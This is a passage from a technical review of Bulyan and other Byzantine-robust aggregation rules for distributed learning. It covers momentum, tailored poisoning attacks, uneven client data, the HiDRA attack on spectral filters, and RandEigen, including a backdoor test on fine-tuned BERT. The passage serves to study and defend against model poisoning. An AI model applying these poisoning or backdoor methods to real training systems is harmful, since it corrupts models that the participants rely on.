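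Bulyan's inventors had earlier described the problem as one of late training, but in the abstract of their 2021 paper on momentum, El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote that the two recent attacks often stopped a model "from even fitting the training set". A talk on *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* lists "vanishing uncertainty", meaning noise that dies away, among the non-standard assumptions of earlier work.

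### Momentum at the workers

If the gradient is too short compared with the noise, one remedy is to improve that ratio before the server aggregates anything. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to do this with momentum, a common technique that replaces each gradient with a running sum of past ones. The sum multiplies older gradients by a factor μ, slightly below 1, at every step:

$$G_t^{(i)} = \sum_{u=0}^{t} \mu^{\,t-u}\, g_u^{(i)} ,$$

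where $g_u^{(i)}$ is worker i's gradient at step u. Usually the server computes this sum from its aggregated updates. In their version, each worker computes its own sum and sends that, and Bulyan then filters the sums. The two versions are identical if the server averages, but not if it uses Bulyan.

Suppose μ = 0.9 and the true gradient stays constant for a while. The sum makes the gradient 1/(1−μ) = 10 times as long. Independent noise partly cancels, so it grows only by a factor of 1/√(1−μ²), about 2.3. The ratio of gradient to noise therefore rises by a factor of about 4.4.

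The attack weakens by the same factor. If the server computes the momentum, a shift of 1.5s that gets through in every round builds up to 15s. If the workers compute it, the attacker must still stay within the spread of what honest workers send. That spread is now 2.3s, so a shift of 1.5 deviations is about 3.4s, and the server does not accumulate it further.

On MNIST, with 12 of 51 workers corrupted and a shift of 1.5 deviations, the attack reduced the highest accuracy under Bulyan by about 15% when the server computed the momentum, but by only 1% when the workers computed it. Bulyan did better than both Krum and the median with momentum at the workers, but no better than either with momentum at the server. The 15% loss also counts against the early-stopping argument, because it is measured on the best accuracy the model ever reached.

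The improvement was also clear on CIFAR-10, where five of 25 workers were corrupted, and it was larger with a lower learning rate. With smaller steps, the true gradient changes less from one round to the next, so successive gradients reinforce each other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues advise operators to set μ as high and the learning rate as low as they can without harming ordinary training.

The same experiments also included the attack from *Fall of Empires*, in which the corrupted workers send −0.1 times the honest mean. With the number of Byzantine workers that Bulyan permits, this attack had no visible effect on Bulyan on MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10. When the gradient is small compared with the noise, so is this attack's push, whereas the small-shift attack's push grows with the noise.

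Worker momentum did not restore the formal guarantee. Half of the 400 attacked runs used it, and at most six of those ever met the noise condition. Worker momentum can even raise the ratio of noise to gradient near a minimum. The gradient changes direction there, so old and new gradients partly cancel while the noise still accumulates. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest switching back to server momentum in that case.

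The 2021 version of the study covered six defences and 3,680 runs. El Mhamdi and colleagues found that worker momentum always improved the highest accuracy in settings where an attack had reduced it by at least 20%. Momentum recovered at least 20% in more than 60% of those settings, and less in the rest.

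## Later tests: tailored attacks, unlike data and the remaining effect of dimension

The small-shift attack shifts every entry of the gradient in the same direction, whatever the model is currently learning. An attacker who also works out the direction of training can choose the sign of each shift separately and do more harm with shifts of the same size.

### Attacks fitted to the rule

Fang and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem. In each round, the attacker predicts how every parameter would move without the attack. The compromised clients then send the vectors that push the model farthest in the opposite direction under the server's aggregation rule.

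Because Bulyan begins with Krum, they reused the vectors they had built for Krum instead of designing a version for Bulyan. They trained a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them compromised. Bulyan needs at least 83 clients when f = 20, so this setup met its requirement. Bulyan selected 60 local models and averaged 20 values per parameter.

| Attacker's knowledge | Error rate under Bulyan |
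|---|---|
| No attack | 14% |
| Data of the compromised clients only | 36% |
| Data of all clients | 38% |

Access to the honest clients' data added only two percentage points to the attack's effect. The attack therefore does not need the full knowledge that the 2018 threat model gives the attacker.

The direction of the push matters a lot for rules that filter each coordinate. Using the same data set and type of classifier, Fang and colleagues also tried pushing the model as far as possible without regard to direction. With trimmed mean, the error rate was 10%, compared with 52% when they pushed against the direction of training. With the median, the error rates were 12% and 29%. Krum failed either way, with error rates of 87% and 80%.

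Bulyan's 38% lies between the results for the median and trimmed mean, but Bulyan faced an attack made for a different rule, and the best attack on Bulyan must do at least as much damage. An extra filter may not help much. Fang and colleagues tried rejecting local models that raised the loss on a separate validation set. This filter worked against their attack on trimmed mean but not against their attack on Krum, the one that carries over to Bulyan.

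In 2021, Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr took this approach further in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, where they optimise a shift against a given rule. They had earlier worked with Chang on Cronus, a system for collaborative learning. In the tests of Cronus, Chang and colleagues gave each rule as many malicious clients as it claims to tolerate and reported its accuracy under the most damaging of several attacks. For Bulyan, this was the small-shift attack on all four data sets:

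| Data set | Honest and malicious clients | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 32 and 9 | 94.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST | 28 and 8 | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 16 and 4 | 92.8% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 and 4 | 89.0% | 75.6% |

The malicious share is almost the same in every row, so the damage depends heavily on the task. On SVHN the model did little better than guessing among ten digits. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy fell by a relative 15%, compared with 52% in the 2019 experiments, which used a much weaker network.

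Under attack on CIFAR-10, Krum reached 18.0% and Bulyan 75.6%, but Krum faced 13 malicious clients and Bulyan only four, because Bulyan's claimed tolerance is lower. The result is therefore weak evidence of which rule would do better against the same attackers.

### When clients hold different data

In federated learning, honest workers usually draw their data from different distributions, which violates an assumption behind Bulyan's guarantees. For example, a hospital's records reflect the diseases of its region, and a phone stores one person's messages. Honest gradients then differ because the data differ, and both stages of Bulyan can treat those differences as faults.

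Suppose 39 hospitals train a model with f = 9 and none of them is malicious. Nine treat a disease that the other 30 never see, so their gradients are similar to each other but far from the rest. In its first call, Krum scores each gradient by its distances to its 28 nearest neighbours. A gradient from the larger group has 29 similar ones, while one from the smaller group has only eight and must count 20 distant ones. Krum picks from the larger group in at least 20 of its 21 calls, and trimming discards any gradient picked from the smaller group if it stands out. Nearly a quarter of the hospitals then have no influence on what the model learns about the disease, and the server cannot distinguish them from nine colluding attackers.

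Trimming can prevent learning even if no group is in the minority overall. Suppose ten clients each hold images of a different digit, and each sends 1 on a coordinate that matters for its own digit and 0 on the other nine. The average is 0.1 on every coordinate. With f = 1, Bulyan selects eight vectors and averages the six values closest to the median on each coordinate. At most one of the eight values is 1, so the median is 0 and the server keeps six zeros. The update is therefore zero on every coordinate, and the model learns nothing.

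Larger batches do not solve this problem, because a client with examples of only one digit never trains on the other nine. Worker momentum does not help either, because it preserves any lasting difference between clients. Attackers can hide in those differences as they hide in noise, and the range R in Bulyan's coordinate bound no longer shrinks as each worker uses more data.

No other rule can avoid the problem completely. Let G² be an upper bound on the average squared distance between the honest clients' full gradients and their mean. *Fixing by Mixing* cites a proof that no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient below the order of (f/n)·G², because the server cannot always tell an unusual honest client from a Byzantine one. But rules differ greatly in how far they exceed that minimum.

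Tripathi and colleagues tested Bulyan on clients with very different data. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients so unevenly that some had only a few of the ten classes, and trained a small network of about 10,000 parameters. The server contacted ten clients per round, and the attacks used two malicious ones. The figures below are accuracies averaged over all rounds of training, so both slow learning and a poor final model lower them.

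| Rule | No attack | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 39.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 45.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 47.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0% | 35.7% |
| Bulyan | 39.0% | 33.8% |
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% |

Even without an attack, Bulyan was far behind most of the other rules. Its average was higher under four of the six attacks than under none, so the attacks explain little of its low accuracy. The more likely cause is that it throws away so much honest information. Trimmed mean without Krum did 16 points better, which agrees with the small-shift experiments of 2019, although the two rules may also have kept different numbers of values.

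Bulyan needs at least 11 participants to tolerate two malicious clients, but the server in this test contacted only ten. If the code followed the 2018 formula with f = 2, Bulyan selected six models and averaged two values per parameter. The results show how Bulyan performs in a small federated system, but they are not evidence against its guarantee.

### Mixing gradients before filtering

*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing as a remedy for unlike data. Before the server applies its rule, it replaces each received vector with the average of that vector and its n−f−1 nearest neighbours. The mixed vectors lie much closer together than the originals, so the rule is less likely to treat differences between honest workers as faults.

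The main experiments cover Krum, trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, but not Bulyan. Seventeen workers, four of them Byzantine, trained a network with worker momentum on MNIST, with the data split as unevenly as in the work of Tripathi and colleagues. The Byzantine workers used five different attacks. Averaging without any Byzantine workers reached 98.0% accuracy.

| Rule | Worst accuracy without mixing | Worst accuracy with mixing |
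|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

Without mixing, Krum was no better than guessing under the small-shift attack, and trimmed mean failed when attackers reversed the sign of their gradients. Bulyan combines a version of each rule, so there is little reason to expect it to work well on such data without mixing.

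The paper does not explain why it leaves Bulyan out. With four Byzantine workers, Bulyan would need 19 workers, two more than the experiment had. But the CIFAR-10 tests also used 17 workers with two or three Byzantine ones, and Bulyan needs only 11 or 15 workers for those.

The theory gives little support for combining the two. If a rule is (f, κ)-robust, mixing first makes the combination robust with a new constant

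$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1) .$$

The repaired proof of Bulyan's convergence also shows that Bulyan satisfies this criterion with κ at most 9(n−f). For 39 workers and f = 9, this limits κ to 270, and the formula then limits κ′ to about 650. This larger limit does not prove that mixing would harm Bulyan in practice. For Krum with 17 workers and f = 4, accuracy rose from 10% to 70% with mixing, even though the formula gives a worse constant with mixing (about 24) than without (about 8.7).

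The single-coordinate attack is a more serious obstacle. In the earlier example with a million parameters, 39 workers and f = 9, each of the nine attackers adds just under 1,000s to the same entry, and their vectors are still slightly closer to each honest vector than the other honest vectors are. Every group of 30 that the server averages therefore contains all nine, so every mixed vector carries 9/30 of the false entry, or about 300s. Trimming cannot remove this error because all the mixed vectors share it. Under Bulyan alone, the error on that parameter would be about s.

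Mixing can thus reduce the error of the whole vector but lose the limit on each coordinate that Bulyan was designed to provide. The five attacks in the experiments did not include the single-coordinate attack, so the accuracies in the table do not reflect this weakness.

### Bounds with and without √d

Because small errors on every parameter add up, Bulyan's total error can reach the order of s√d. Chang and colleagues list Bulyan's error at this order, next to a spectral filter whose error does not depend on d. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, divide rules into "weak" and "strong" ones along the same line. Let ε be the share of corrupted vectors and ν the largest standard deviation of the honest vectors along any direction. The greatest distance between the output and the honest mean is then, up to constants and logarithms,

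$$\nu\sqrt{\varepsilon d}\ \text{ for weak rules}, \qquad \nu\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for strong ones}.$$

If the noise is independent and equal on all coordinates, ν equals s, and for a million parameters the two bounds differ by a factor of 1,000. The weak rules in the comparison are the median, trimmed mean and geometric median, and Bulyan belongs with them although it is not listed.

Most strong rules are spectral filters of the kind Diakonikolas and Kane describe. They remove or down-weight outlying vectors until the vectors' largest variance in any direction falls below a threshold.

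The usual way to find that direction takes on the order of d³ operations. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this would take about 150 seconds on one processor core for just 10,000 parameters. Existing implementations therefore split the vectors into blocks (of 1,000 coordinates, for example) and filter each block separately.

Choudhary and colleagues exploit this weakness with an attack called HiDRA. The corrupted vectors push the average towards zero in every block while keeping the variance just below the threshold, so the filter removes none of them. The error in one block is modest, but with c blocks the total is √c times as large. Since c is proportional to d, the total error again grows as √d. Trimming one coordinate at a time is the extreme case, with blocks of size one. With 20% of the vectors corrupted, HiDRA reduced accuracy from over 80% to below 10% in several tests, while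 earlier attacks lowered it by less than five points.

### Do spectral filters replace Bulyan?

When there are few workers, the server can avoid using on the order of d³ operations. It can calculate the inner products of the n vectors from the pairwise distances that Krum already needs, and these inner products determine the variance along every direction. Finding the direction then takes on the order of n²d operations, and Choudhary and colleagues give the same figure for approximate methods. With 100 workers and a million parameters, n²d is 10¹⁰, while d³ is 10¹⁸.

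The shortage of vectors is harder to overcome. The theorem that Chang and colleagues use requires on the order of (d/ε)·log d vectors. For a million parameters and ε = 0.2, that is about 70 million clients, ignoring the unknown constant factor.

With fewer vectors, the bound only appears to be dimension-free. A set of m honest vectors can vary in at most m−1 directions, so one of them must contain at least 1/(m−1) of the total variance. If the noise is independent, the largest standard deviation in the sample is therefore at least about s√(d/m), which still grows with √d. With a million parameters and 30 honest workers, that is about 183s, and a filter that treated that much variation as suspicious would reject honest workers.

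If nine of 39 workers are Byzantine and the filter's threshold is √20 (about 4.5) times the natural variance, as in existing implementations, we estimate that the nine can send identical vectors about 800s from the honest mean without triggering the filter. These vectors move the average by about 185s.

| Rule | Possible error on one parameter | Possible error of the whole vector |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1,340s | 1,340s |
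| Bulyan | 1.3s | about 900s |
| Spectral filter | 185s | 185s |

The 900s figure for Bulyan assumes that the attackers shift every entry by just under s, so that Krum selects all nine of their vectors. The spectral filter keeps the whole update much closer to the honest mean than Bulyan does, but it lets an attacker put the entire permitted error into one parameter, so neither rule can replace the other when there are so few workers.

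By the same estimate, filtering in blocks of 1,000 coordinates raises the spectral filter's total error only from 185s to about 220s, because each block already has too few vectors. The blocks may therefore explain only part of HiDRA's success. The threshold also matters, because the implementations that Choudhary and colleagues attacked set one limit for all blocks, based on the noisiest, which gives attackers extra room in the less noisy ones.

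Cronus avoids the shortage by having each client train its own model and share only that model's predictions on a public set of unlabelled examples. For CIFAR-10, the server then filters vectors with ten entries, one per class, instead of vectors with as many entries as the model has parameters. Under the strongest attack, Chang and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.0% for Cronus with 15 malicious clients and 16 honest ones, and 75.6% for Bulyan with only four malicious clients. Without an attack, however, Cronus reached only 80.1%, compared with 89.0% for Bulyan. Cronus also requires suitable public data.

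### A faster filter and a language model

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) proposes RandEigen, a spectral filter that does not need blocks. The server multiplies the vectors by a random matrix, which shortens them to a number of coordinates proportional to log d while roughly preserving their geometry. It then looks for the direction of greatest variance among the shortened vectors. It stops removing vectors once the variance has settled, rather than comparing the variance with a fixed threshold. The running time is nearly proportional to nd, as for averaging, but with a much larger constant.

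In tests with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, RandEigen took 2 to 3 seconds per round on a network with about 260,000 parameters. Filters that work in blocks took 32 to 42 seconds, and plain averaging took less than 0.01 seconds. Under the HiDRA attack, the model reached 93.4% accuracy on MNIST with RandEigen and about 10% with the older filters.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, with about 134 million parameters to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Four of the 20 clients were malicious. Under HiDRA, accuracy was 92.7% with RandEigen, compared with 43.7% and 47.1% for two filters that work in blocks. Against a backdoor attack, RandEigen reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 6.6%.

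The proof assumes that fewer than one in 12 vectors are corrupted, while some tests corrupted one in five or more. Its guarantee that the random projection preserves a vector's chance of removal to within about 0.11 holds with a probability of at least 1 − 8/d^0.225, which is 88% for BERT but only 52% for the smaller network. HiDRA exploits the fixed thresholds of older filters, so its failure against RandEigen does not show how well an attack designed for RandEigen's stopping rule would work.

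Lee and colleagues leave Bulyan out of their main comparisons, although they had enough clients to include it. Bulyan needs 83 clients to tolerate 20 malicious ones, and the image tests had 100. It needs 19 to tolerate four, and the BERT test had 20. They compare RandEigen only with other strong rules and plain averaging, so their results do not show how Bulyan would perform when fine-tuning a language model. They also warn that limiting the error in each round is not a complete defence, because an attack might succeed without moving any single update very far.
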